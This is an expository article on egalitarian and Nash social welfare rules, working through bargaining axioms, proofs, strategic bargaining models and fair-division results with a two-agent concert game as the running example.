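# Egalitarian and Nash social welfare: two rules for sharing a joint outcome among agents

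## Payoffs, disagreement points and welfare functions

Egalitarian and Nash social welfare are two rules for choosing a single outcome on behalf of several agents who must all accept it. An agent may be a person, a firm, a state, or a computer program acting for one of these. The egalitarian rule selects the outcome in which the worst-off agent does best. The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains. Economists usually compare both with the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of payoffs. The egalitarian and Nash rules come from bargaining theory and political philosophy, and machine-learning researchers now use them as training objectives for groups of agents.

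The choice between the rules matters when many agreements would leave every agent better off than no agreement, but the agents prefer different ones. Examples of such situations in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) include trade between two nations and negotiation between an employer and a labour union.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a small game in which two agents each choose a concert, Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach (outcome A), agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky (outcome B), each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Both agents prefer either concert to a mismatch, but agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B.

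### The parts of a bargaining problem

A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Nash, who used the word utility, built such numbers out of choices between gambles, following the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. His Mr. Smith may know that he will get a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or that a coin toss will decide between the two cars. If Smith ranks all such prospects consistently, one can attach numbers to them so that the number for a gamble is the average of the numbers for its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

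u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

Smith's preferences only partly determine these numbers, because multiplying them all by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, gives numbers that describe the same preferences.

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, an agent's payoff is its expected total reward when every agent follows a given policy, or rule for choosing actions. Stastny and colleagues discount this total by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is below 1.

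A *lottery* over outcomes is an agreement to let chance decide among them. In the concert game the agents might toss one coin in public and both go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. It has to be one coin that both can see. If each tossed a coin of its own, they would miss each other half the time, and their expected payoffs would fall to (1.5, 0.75), which is less for both of them than either concert. With a shared coin of any bias, A comes up with some probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the expected payoffs are

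(4p + 2(1 − p), p + 2(1 − p)) = (2 + 2p, 2 − p).

The *feasible set* contains every list of payoffs that the agents can reach by agreement, including by lottery. Lotteries make the set convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash also assumed that the set is compact (bounded and containing its boundary), so any continuous function of the payoffs has a maximum on it. In the concert game, the feasible set is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 1).

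An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no other feasible outcome makes some agent better off and none worse off. In this triangle, the Pareto-optimal points are those on the edge from (2, 2) to (4, 1), along which agent 1 gains two units for every unit that agent 2 gives up. Pareto optimality rules out the rest of the triangle, but we need a welfare function to choose a point on the edge.

The *disagreement point* consists of the payoffs that the agents get if they reach no agreement. An agent's *gain* is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff. In the concert game the disagreement point is (0, 0), so gains and payoffs are equal. They differ in Nash's example, where Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns five goods that are worth 12 to him in total, and Jack owns four that are worth 6 to him. If they fail to trade, they keep what they have, so the disagreement point is (12, 6).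 In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack his book, whip, ball and bat in return for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill then holds goods worth 24 to him and Jack holds goods worth 11 to him, so their gains are 12 and 5.

For trained agents, the disagreement point is the return each agent gets if cooperation fails. Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, that designers have to specify this point but usually leave it implicit. This omission matters because moving the disagreement point can change which outcome maximizes the product of gains or the smallest gain.

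### The formulas, and what they select

A *welfare function* turns the list of all agents' payoffs into one number, and the outcome with the highest number counts as best. Write uᵢ for the payoff of agent i and dᵢ for its disagreement payoff. Then, for n agents:

- Egalitarian welfare: min(u₁ − d₁, …, uₙ − dₙ)
- Nash welfare: (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)
- Utilitarian welfare: u₁ + … + uₙ

The utilitarian formula needs no disagreement point, because subtracting the same constants from every outcome's sum does not change the ranking of outcomes. The Nash formula applies only to outcomes in which every agent receives at least its disagreement payoff. Without this restriction, an outcome that left two agents worse off could score well, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. When all gains are positive, maximising their product is equivalent to maximising the sum of their logarithms,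 which is often easier.

In the concert game, every candidate worth considering is a lottery that gives A some probability p, so applying each rule means choosing p.

The sum is (2 + 2p) + (2 − p) = 4 + p. It rises with p, so the utilitarian rule selects p = 1, which is outcome A.

Agent 2's gain, 2 − p, is always the smaller of the two. It falls as p rises, so the egalitarian rule selects p = 0, which is outcome B.

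The product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p². Its slope, 2 − 4p, is zero at p = 1/2. The Nash rule therefore selects the fair coin, with expected payoffs (3, 1.5) and a product of 4.5.

| Outcome | Expected payoffs | Sum | Smallest gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (2, 2) | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| A with probability 1/4, otherwise B | (2.5, 1.75) | 4.25 | 1.75 | 4.375 |
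| A with probability 1/2, otherwise B | (3, 1.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| A | (4, 1) | **5** | 1 | 4 |

Without lotteries, the Nash rule could not choose between A and B, since both have a product of 4. This tie is specific to these payoffs, but lotteries prevent such ties in general because they make the feasible set convex. In a convex feasible set where all agents can gain at once, exactly one point has the largest product. Nash relied on this, and he accepted the odd consequence that a fair bargain might let chance decide who benefits.

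The two rules also give different results for Bill and Jack. Nash's trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, for a product of 60. Under the egalitarian rule, which maximises the smallest gain, the rest of the trade would stay the same, but Jack would hand over the knife with probability 1/8. Each man's expected gain would then be 6.75. This equality may not be meaningful, because Nash regarded the units of the two men's utilities as arbitrary.

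### When the choice of rule does not matter

If all agents share one payoff, the rules select the same outcomes. Suppose each outcome gives all n agents the same gain v ≥ 0. The sum of gains is then nv, the smallest gain is v and the product is vⁿ, and all of these are largest where v is largest. The agents have nothing to bargain about, though they may still fail to coordinate, for instance over a noisy channel, as Stastny and colleagues point out.

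Symmetric problems are also easy, though for a different reason. A two-agent problem is symmetric if both agents have the same disagreement payoff and (b, a) is feasible whenever (a, b) is. The agents' interests conflict in Stastny and colleagues' version of the concert game, where the payoffs are (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky. Choosing the concert with a fair coin gives each agent an expected payoff of 2.5, which raises the smallest gain from 2 to 2.5 and the product of the gains from 6 to 6.25. The expected sum is 5 whatever the odds, so the utilitarian rule ranks them all equally.

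Stastny and colleagues go further and claim that every *impartial* welfare function recommends the even lottery in symmetric games, where impartial means that swapping the agents' payoffs leaves the welfare of an outcome unchanged. This is slightly too strong. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, lists an "elitist" rule that equates welfare with the payoff of the best-off agent. This rule is impartial, but it ranks either concert for certain, at 3, above the even lottery, at 2.5. The claim holds if the rule also never ranks a more unequal split of the same total above a more equal one. If (a, b) is feasible in a symmetric game, so is its mirror image (b, a), and an even lottery between the two gives each agent (a + b)/2. The lottery splits the same total equally, so such a rule ranks it at least as high as (a, b). The best point with equal payoffs is therefore at least as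 good as any other point in the feasible set. Egalitarian, Nash and utilitarian welfare all meet the added condition.

Money can have the same effect. If both agents value money in proportion to its amount and can pay each other, they can find the deal with the largest total profit and then divide that profit however they like. Nash noted that his solution then gives both agents the same money profit. When profits are measured in the same currency, this equal split is also the egalitarian division, and any division of the largest total satisfies the utilitarian rule.

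Impartiality can rule out some outcomes even in lopsided problems. Stastny and colleagues compare payoffs of (15, 10) with payoffs of (1, 11). Both are Pareto optimal in their example, because agent 2 gets slightly more from (1, 11). But an impartial rule must rank (1, 11) level with (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both agents. So no impartial rule that favours improvements for everyone can prefer (1, 11) to (15, 10). The same test can't decide between A's payoffs of (4, 1) and payoffs of (2, 2) in the original concert game. Swapping A's payoffs gives (1, 4), and under either (4, 1) or (1, 4) one agent does better than under (2, 2) and the other does worse. Choosing between them requires deciding how much a loss to one agent weighs against a gain to another.

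### Selecting one point and ranking every outcome

The same formulas are used to define a *solution* in bargaining theory and a *ranking* in social choice theory. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the standard definitions, in which a bargaining problem is a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d is the disagreement point, and a solution is a function that assigns one point of S to every such pair. Endriss defines a social welfare ordering as a relation that compares any two lists of payoffs, feasible or not. The relation is transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

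One can try to derive a solution from any ranking by taking the highest-ranked point in the feasible set, but not every solution comes from a ranking. In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution that gives the agents gains in proportion to the most each could get. In the concert game those maxima are 4 and 2, so the solution is (3, 1.5), the same as Nash's. If lotteries that give A more than an even chance are forbidden, (3, 1.5) is still available, but agent 1's maximum drops to 3. The gains must then be in the ratio 3 to 2, which moves the solution to about (2.57, 1.71). Since both points are available in both cases, a fixed ranking with a single best point in each set could not produce both choices. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore does not come from such a ranking, while the egalitarian and Nash solutions do, given the disagreement point.

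A ranking has to make comparisons that a bargainer never faces. Endriss notes that the lists (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie under the egalitarian rule because the worst-off agent gets 1 in both, although the other two agents are better off in (1, 7, 8). The *leximin* rule breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third, and so on. However, no function that gives each list a single real number can reproduce the leximin ranking for all possible lists. Stastny and colleagues deal with such ties more simply, by considering only Pareto-optimal outcomes when they maximise the smallest gain.

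In bargaining, the disagreement point is part of the problem because it specifies what happens if a negotiator walks away. A society ranking its possible arrangements often has no such event to refer to, so Endriss writes egalitarian and Nash welfare with payoffs instead of gains. This amounts to setting everyone's disagreement payoff to zero, which is harmless in the concert game but can cause serious problems elsewhere.

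The two rules have separate origins. Nash (1950) studied bargaining between two people and derived the product as the only formula that meets a short list of conditions. The concern for the worst-off owes much of its prominence to the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) dealt with the basic institutions of a society. Rawls held that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. He measured advantage in goods such as income and opportunity, and economists restated the idea in terms of payoffs. Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977) brought equal gains into bargaining theory. This egalitarian solution assumes that one agent's payoff can be meaningfully compared with another's, as when payoffs stand for what each agent would be willing to pay. On Nash's view, as Rachmilevitch describes it, such comparisons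 make no sense.

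## The case for maximising the product of gains

The case for the Nash rule starts from the problem that agents' payoffs may not be comparable. If they aren't, equal gains and the total gain have no meaning, because both depend on arbitrary units. Nash wanted a division that two people could work out from their separate preferences alone, and he proved that only one division meets a short list of conditions. He described the solution as the amount of satisfaction each person should expect from the opportunity to bargain, not as a moral ideal. He assumed that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's tastes.

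### Nash's axioms

Economists usually state the conditions as four axioms:

- *Pareto optimality*: the solution is never a point that both agents could improve on.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged, they receive equal gains.
- *Scale and offset invariance*: multiplying one agent's payoffs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, converts the solution in the same way and changes nothing else.
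- *Contraction independence*: if the solution of a large feasible set also lies in a smaller set inside it, and the disagreement point is the same, then it is the solution of the smaller set too.

Nash took symmetry to mean that the two people bargain equally well. In his account of utility, the multiplier and the offset of a person's payoffs are both arbitrary. Invariance follows from this, so he did not list it as a condition on the solution. He fixed the offset by assigning zero to the failure to agree, but the multiplier remained arbitrary, and a solution that changed with it would depend on something that isn't in anyone's preferences.

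Nash defends contraction independence as follows. Suppose two rational people would accept some bargain c as fair when a large set of bargains is open to them. Then they should also be willing to make a looser commitment to ignore every bargain outside some smaller set that contains c. This leaves them only the smaller set to bargain over, and they should still agree on c.

The concert game shows how strict the invariance requirement is. Tripling agent 2's payoffs changes outcome A to (4, 3) and outcome B to (2, 6), but leaves both agents' preferences the same. The utilitarian rule nevertheless switches from A to B, and the egalitarian rule switches from B to a lottery that selects A with probability 4/5. The Nash rule still selects the fair coin, because tripling one agent's payoffs triples every product.

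None of the four axioms is redundant, because for each one there is another rule that violates it and satisfies the other three. The egalitarian rule violates only invariance, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution violates only contraction independence. Maximising a product that gives one agent's gain a larger exponent violates only symmetry, and always leaving the agents at the disagreement point violates only Pareto optimality.

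### The proof

Suppose the feasible set is convex and compact, and both agents can gain. We subtract the disagreement payoffs, so that disagreement is at (0, 0), and let (a, b) be the point with the largest product of payoffs. We then divide agent 1's payoffs by a and agent 2's by b, which moves this point to (1, 1). Every product is divided by ab, so (1, 1) still has the largest product, which is now 1. By invariance, reversing these conversions turns the solution of the rescaled problem into the solution of the original.

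The next step is to show that no feasible point (x, y) has x + y > 2. Suppose one did. Convexity makes every point on the straight line from (1, 1) to (x, y) feasible. A point a fraction t of the way along has the product

(1 + t(x − 1))(1 + t(y − 1)) = 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1).

The term in t is positive, and for small enough t it outweighs the term in t². The product would then exceed 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1).

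So every feasible point that leaves neither agent worse off than disagreement lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). We can treat this triangle as a bargaining problem of its own. It is symmetric, so its solution must give the agents equal gains, and (1, 1) is the only Pareto optimal point that does.

Finally, the rescaled set lies inside the triangle and contains (1, 1). By contraction independence, (1, 1) is also its solution, and undoing the rescaling gives (a, b). Instead of the triangle, Nash used a large square with one side along the line x + y = 2, which also includes outcomes that leave someone below the disagreement payoff. With n agents, the line becomes x₁ + … + xₙ = n and the argument is otherwise the same.

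The last step is unnecessary in the concert game. Dividing agent 1's payoffs by 3 and agent 2's by 1.5 turns A into (4/3, 2/3) and B into (2/3, 4/3), which makes the problem symmetric. Anyone who accepts invariance, symmetry and Pareto optimality must therefore accept the fair coin. Contraction independence matters when no rescaling can make the problem symmetric, for example when the agents may not use lotteries that give A more than an even chance. The Nash solution is still the fair coin in that case, even though the restriction rules out outcomes that only agent 1 preferred to it.

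William Thomson objected to this. If a contraction hurts one agent's prospects, he asked, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" Nash's defence doesn't quite answer him, because it concerns a restriction that both agents adopt voluntarily once they know the fair bargain, whereas Thomson had in mind a change that takes options away from one of them. Someone who thinks that unchosen options can support a claim to a larger share has a reason to reject the axiom. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced contraction independence with a monotonicity condition and obtained their own unique solution from the resulting four axioms.

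### From one bargain to a ranking of societies

Nash's theorem selects a point for two bargainers. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) uses the product of gains to rank all the states open to a society. It measures gains from an *origin*, a state that is one of the worst for every individual, instead of from the disagreement point.

Their axioms are Pareto optimality, anonymity, continuity and a form of pairwise independence. Pareto optimality makes the ranking respond to improvements for everyone. Anonymity stops it from depending on who holds which preferences, and continuity stops very small changes from abruptly reversing it. The product form comes mainly from the version of pairwise independence. Under this axiom, the ranking of two states can depend only on how each person ranks lotteries over those states and the origin, and any two pairs of states with the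 same pattern of preferences must be ranked the same way.

A person's choices among such lotteries reveal the ratios between their own gains in different states. Someone who is indifferent between state y for certain and an even chance of state x or the origin must gain twice as much at x as at y. These choices don't reveal whether one person's gain is larger than another's, so the social ranking can depend only on each person's own ratios.

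The concert game shows why this leads to a product. Moving from B, with gains of (2, 2), to A, with gains of (4, 1), doubles agent 1's gain and halves agent 2's. Suppose society ranked A above B. Then every change that doubles agent 1's gain and halves agent 2's would be an improvement, and by anonymity, so would every change that halves agent 1's gain and doubles agent 2's. The move from A back to B is such a change, so B would also rank above A, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out ranking B above A, so the two must tie. The product rule gives the same result, since both products are 4.

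Multiplying one person's gain by any positive number and dividing another's by the same number must leave social welfare unchanged. Under Pareto optimality, outcomes with larger products of gains then rank above those with smaller products. This ranking doesn't require comparing one person's welfare with another's, but it does require a worst state from which to measure gains, and choosing a different worst state can change the ranking.

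### What survives when the axioms are weaker

Contraction independence attracts most of the criticism, so it matters how much of the Nash rule depends on it. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, studied solutions that may choose several outcomes at once, including in problems without lotteries. Their setting uses a corresponding condition from the economist Kenneth Arrow: when the feasible set shrinks and at least one chosen outcome remains, the new choices must be exactly the old choices that are still available.

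Arrow's condition has two parts. The first requires that when the set of available outcomes shrinks, any chosen outcome that remains must still be chosen. Thomson objected to this part. The second requires that when the set grows and at least one of the old choices is still chosen, all of them must be. Nakada and Nakamura kept the first part and argued against the second.

In their example, outcome E is equitable but gives everyone a low payoff, and outcome U is unequal but has a high total. An arbitrator who cannot weigh equity against the total accepts both. Then a third outcome, E′, becomes available. It is better than E for everyone but has a lower total than U. The sensible response is to accept U and E′ and drop E. Arrow's condition forbids this, because it requires an arbitrator who still accepts U to keep accepting E as well.

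Nakada and Nakamura replaced the condition about growing sets with two milder ones. First, an outcome that the rule chooses from each of two sets must also be a choice from their union. Second, if a set grows but all the choices from the larger set were already in the smaller one, every choice from the smaller set must also be a choice from the larger. They proved that these conditions, together with efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, characterise a family they called *coarse Nash solutions*.

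A coarse Nash solution accepts an outcome x unless some feasible outcome y counts as an improvement on it. Whether y counts depends on the list of changes log yᵢ − log xᵢ, one for each agent. The set of lists that count as improvements must be open, include every list in which all agents gain, and exclude every list in which none does. It must also be closed under addition, so that two improvements in a row make an improvement.

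If every list with a positive sum counts as an improvement, the result is the ordinary Nash rule. If only lists in which everyone gains count, the solution accepts every outcome for which no alternative is better for all agents. Other members of the family lie between these two, including one that rejects an outcome only if moving to another would increase several weighted versions of the product at once.

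Another solution rejects x only if y benefits everyone or raises the product by more than some threshold. (Nakada and Nakamura describe the threshold as a difference between products, but their definition uses logarithms, which makes it a ratio.) With a threshold of 10 percent, it accepts every lottery in the concert game that gives A a probability between about 5 and 95 percent. It rejects choosing either concert with certainty, because the fair coin's product is 12.5 percent higher.

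If the solution also treats the agents anonymously, it always accepts the outcomes that the Nash rule chooses. The proof resembles the argument about doubling and halving. Suppose a list of changes whose sum is zero or negative counted as an improvement. By anonymity, so would every reshuffling of it among the agents. Adding up all the reshufflings gives a list in which nobody gains, which cannot be an improvement.

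This is only modest support for the Nash rule. The weaker axioms never exclude the outcome it chooses, but they also allow a solution that merely discards outcomes everyone could improve on. They do not support the egalitarian rule, because it violates scale invariance, which Nakada and Nakamura did not weaken.

### What negotiators would agree to without an arbitrator

Nash also wanted to know whether self-interested bargainers would reach his solution under explicit rules. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to bargainers who can threaten each other and proposed a game in which both make take-it-or-leave-it demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded. Otherwise both get their disagreement payoffs.

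In Nash's demand game, any Pareto-optimal division that leaves neither player below its disagreement payoff is an equilibrium, because a player who demanded more would prevent agreement. Nash therefore made the players slightly unsure where the boundary of the feasible set lies, so that a larger demand makes failure more likely but not certain. In equilibrium, raising either player's demanded gain by 1 percent adds the same risk of failure. As the uncertainty shrinks, every equilibrium with some chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution.

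In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, one player proposes a division and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer, and so on with no fixed end. This is closer to ordinary haggling than simultaneous ultimatums are. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) examined two reasons why such players might want to settle, impatience and the fear that talks will break down. In both versions the equilibrium is unique, and it approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, provided the modeller chooses the payoffs and the disagreement point to suit the version.

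Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, give a short proof for the version with breakdown. Suppose that each refusal ends the talks with probability p, leaving both players with their disagreement payoffs, which we set to zero. The equilibrium must not rely on threats that a player would not want to carry out. Each proposer therefore offers the other exactly what the other could expect from refusing. Let (u₁, u₂) be the payoffs when player 1 proposes and (v₁, v₂) the payoffs when player 2 does. Then

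v₁ = (1 − p)u₁ and u₂ = (1 − p)v₂.

It follows that u₁u₂ = u₁(1 − p)v₂ = v₁v₂, so both proposals have the same product of gains. As p falls towards zero, the two proposals approach each other. Since they lie on either side of the point with the largest product, they must converge to that point.

In the concert game, a 10 percent risk of breakdown leads agent 1 to propose a lottery that gives A a probability of about 58 percent. Agent 2 would propose about 42 percent if it went first. With a 1 percent risk, the proposals are about 50.8 and 49.2 percent, so going first gives almost no advantage and the agents settle on a nearly fair coin toss.

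When the pressure to agree comes from impatience, the result holds only if the players are equally patient. If they are not, the limit is a weighted Nash solution that favours the more patient player. For example, if two players divide a dollar and value money in proportion to its amount, a player who discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two-thirds of the dollar. If each round of delay instead costs each player a fixed sum, the player with the lower cost takes all or nearly all of the surplus.

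The disagreement point must also be what the players get from an impasse or a breakdown, not what they could get by leaving to deal with someone else. Suppose that two equally patient players are dividing a dollar. If one has an outside offer of 30 cents, it makes no difference, because that player would get about 50 cents anyway. An outside offer of 60 cents raises that player's share to 60 cents and no further. Using the outside offer as the disagreement payoff in Nash's formula would instead give 65 cents in the first case and 80 in the second. Binmore and colleagues note that this practice is common in models of wage negotiations.

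Small changes to the rules can remove the prediction. If the players can divide the dollar only into whole cents, and a one-round delay reduces the dollar's value to them by less than 1 percent, every division is an equilibrium.

A more serious limit is that this strategic argument, unlike Nash's formula and axioms, does not extend easily from two players to larger groups. Binmore and colleagues report an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns to propose a division and the other two must both agree. Unless the players are very impatient, every division can again be an equilibrium. Assuming that players ignore earlier offers restores a unique answer, but Binmore and colleagues found that assumption hard to justify even with two players.

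Even for two players, the argument supports the Nash solution as a prediction of what they will agree to. Binmore and colleagues say their theory has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement would be or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. The prediction still matters to a designer whose agents can reject the arbiter's proposal and negotiate instead, because an agent that expects the Nash payoff from negotiating has little reason to accept less.

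### Dividing goods without much envy

Computer scientists arrived at the product differently, through problems such as allocating course places or offices. An allocation is free of envy if nobody would prefer another agent's bundle to their own. This may be impossible when the goods are indivisible. If two people want one painting, the one who goes without will envy the other. The usual substitute is *envy-freeness up to one good*, or EF1, which requires that whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy.

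In 2019 Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues showed that an allocation with the largest product of payoffs always satisfies EF1, if an agent's payoff is the sum of the values of its goods and it is possible to give everyone something they value. Suppose such an allocation failed EF1, so that Ann would still envy Bob whichever good was removed from his bundle. Among the goods in Bob's bundle that Ann values, give her the one with the lowest ratio of Bob's value to hers. Let s be this good's share of the value Ann places on Bob's original bundle. Bob loses at most the fraction s of his payoff. Ann valued her own bundle less than Bob's without the good, so her payoff rises by more than the fraction s/(1 − s). The product is therefore multiplied by more than (1 − s)(1 + s/(1 − s)) = 1, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the largest.

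Suksompong's *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (2022) proves that no other rule offers the same guarantee among those that maximise the sum of some function of each agent's payoff. Yuen and Suksompong's *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2023) generalises this result to rules that maximise any function of the payoffs. These results left open whether another rule could come close, for example by ensuring that removing three goods always ends the envy.

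Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) ruled this out in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*. They considered envy-freeness up to k goods (EFk), which allows up to k goods to be removed from the envied bundle, and a weaker condition, proportionality up to k goods (PROPk), under which at most k extra goods would bring each agent up to 1/n of its value for all the goods together. Among welfare functions that are continuous and strictly increasing for positive payoffs, only those that rank allocations by the product guarantee either condition for a fixed k, however large. The result holds for any fixed number of agents, and even if all the goods are identical.

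The proof starts from any positive payoffs x₁, …, xₙ. Celine and colleagues imagine nL identical goods, each worth xᵢ/L to agent i, so that an equal division gives the agents exactly these payoffs. PROPk requires the rule to give each agent at least L − k goods. When L is very large, k goods are worth almost nothing, so the rule must choose a division arbitrarily close to the equal one. It must therefore rank x₁, …, xₙ at least as high as any other payoffs the agents could get by dividing the same goods.

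One such alternative raises agent 1's payoff by a tiny percentage and lowers agent 2's by the same percentage, which cannot increase welfare. Repeating the step many times, with new goods each time, multiplies agent 1's payoff by some number T and divides agent 2's by T, and welfare has still not increased. The same argument in the opposite direction shows that it has not decreased either. So welfare depends only on the product, as it did when Nakamura and Kaneko let a ranking use nothing but ratios of gains.

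The egalitarian rule fails the test in the following example. Suppose there are eight identical goods, each worth 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, and both agents get nothing if they don't agree.

| Goods for agents 1 and 2 | Payoffs | Sum | Smallest payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | (0, 24) | **24** | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | (4, 12) | 16 | 4 | **48** |
| 5 and 3 | (5, 9) | 14 | 5 | 45 |
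| 6 and 2 | (6, 6) | 12 | **6** | 36 |

The Nash rule splits the goods 4 and 4, and neither agent envies the other. The egalitarian rule splits them 6 and 2. Agent 2 then values its own bundle at 6 and agent 1's at 18, and its envy ends only if we remove four goods from agent 1's bundle. With 80 goods, the egalitarian split is 60 and 20, and we must remove 40. No fixed k is large enough for every such case. The example is needed because the theorem does not directly cover the egalitarian rule, whose welfare function is not strictly increasing. A gain for the better-off agent alone leaves the smallest payoff unchanged.

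The uniqueness results also depend on allowing any positive numbers as values. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, found that several other rules guarantee EF1 when all payoffs are whole numbers. One of them gives an agent with payoff m a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and maximises the total score. It also splits the eight goods 4 and 4. The uniqueness proof for the product does not apply to whole-number payoffs because it relies on goods whose value shrinks towards zero.

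An egalitarian can accept all of these theorems and still reject the conclusion. The egalitarian rule was meant to make the agents equally well off, and the split of 6 and 2 does so, while the equal split of the goods leaves agent 2 three times as well off as agent 1. Envy-freeness does not reflect this difference, because each agent compares bundles by its own valuation. Multiplying all of agent 2's values by 100 would neither create nor remove envy. Because the test is scale-invariant, it is bound to count against a rule that depends on how much each agent benefits from a good.

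Defenders of the Nash rule can answer that the figures of 1 and 3 may reflect only the units in which the agents reported their values. If agent 2 had reported 1 per good, the egalitarian rule would have given it four goods instead of two, while the Nash split would have stayed the same. The egalitarian rule therefore rewards agents for understating what they get from each good. This answer is strong when the values are unverified reports, but much weaker when an outside observer can measure how well off each agent is.

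## The case for maximising the smallest gain

Defenders of the egalitarian rule assume that we can measure different agents' gains on a common scale, an assumption Nash avoided. Bargaining theorists argue for the rule by asking how a solution should respond when the agents gain new options, while philosophers and social choice theorists ask who should prevail when two people's interests conflict. These arguments lead to slightly different versions of the rule.

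### When the agents gain new options

Suppose that two agents get nothing if they disagree, and that the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0). The Nash rule chooses (0.75, 0.75), where the product is 0.5625. Now the agents discover new options, and the corners become (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). Every old option is still available, because the old corner at (0.75, 0.75) lies inside the new set. But the Nash rule now chooses (1, 0.7), where the product is 0.7, and agent 2's payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

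Nothing in the new options seems to justify this loss. For any positive payoff to agent 1, agent 2 can now get more than before. If agent 1 receives 0.9, for example, the most agent 2 can get has risen from 0.3 to 0.73. The egalitarian rule instead raises both agents' payoffs to 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

*Monotonicity* requires that no agent loses when the feasible set grows and the disagreement point stays the same. There are practical as well as moral reasons for this requirement. An agent that expects to lose from a new option has a reason to hide or block it, so a rule that violates monotonicity may discourage agents from looking for better agreements.

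The Nash rule has a partial defence. *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* shows that if new options lower the smaller of two agents' payoffs under the Nash rule, they also raise the total. In the example, the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7. If the old outcome had the higher minimum and at least as high a total, it would also have the higher product, so the rule would still select it. This guarantee does not hold for three or more agents.

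The counterexample also needs a more complicated change than a larger cake. According to *Monotonicity properties of bargaining solutions when applied to economics* (1988), the Nash rule is monotonic when two people divide a single good and its amount increases. At the Nash division, a little more of the good would raise either person's payoff by the same percentage. If returns don't increase and one person got all of the extra, that person would then gain a smaller percentage than the other from a little more, so the rule gives some to both.

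### Kalai's theorem

Kalai (1977) showed that monotonicity, together with some weaker axioms, forces a solution to give the agents gains in fixed proportions, and that symmetry makes those proportions equal. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, proves a version for two agents, in which the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies monotonicity, symmetry, *translation invariance* and *weak Pareto optimality*. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to all of an agent's payoffs, including its disagreement payoff, adds the same constant to what it receives. Weak Pareto optimality rules out an outcome only if some other outcome is better for everyone.

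The theorem also assumes *free disposal*, meaning that agents can throw away any part of their gains. For example, suppose that Bach is the only concert on offer in the concert game. Without free disposal, the agents can reach only the line from (0, 0) to (4, 1), where the only point with equal gains is (0, 0). With free disposal, agent 1 can discard three units, so the agents can reach (1, 1).

To prove this, we subtract the disagreement payoffs and let (t, t) be the highest feasible point with equal gains. By free disposal, the square with corners (0, 0), (t, 0), (0, t) and (t, t) is feasible. This square is itself a symmetric bargaining problem, so its solution must give equal gains, and weak Pareto optimality selects (t, t). The full feasible set contains the square, so by monotonicity each agent must get at least t in the full problem too. If neither agent can get more than t without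 leaving the other with less than t, the solution must be (t, t) and the proof is complete.

Bach with free disposal is an example of the one remaining case. Here t is 1, but (4, 1) is also feasible, so the argument so far shows only that agent 1 receives between 1 and 4. Suppose we add the point (1 + δ, 1 + δ) to the feasible set, for some small positive δ. In this larger set, agent 1 can get more than 1 + δ only if agent 2 gets less, so the solution must be (1 + δ, 1 + δ). By monotonicity, agent 1 received at most 1 + δ in the original set. Since δ can be as small as we like, agent 1 must have received exactly 1.

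The solution therefore discards three units of agent 1's payoff, even though agent 2 would lose nothing if agent 1 kept them. Every monotonic solution must sometimes waste payoffs this way. A solution that was always Pareto optimal would choose (4, 1) when only Bach was available and (2, 2) when only Stravinsky was. With both available, monotonicity would require at least (4, 2), which the agents cannot reach.

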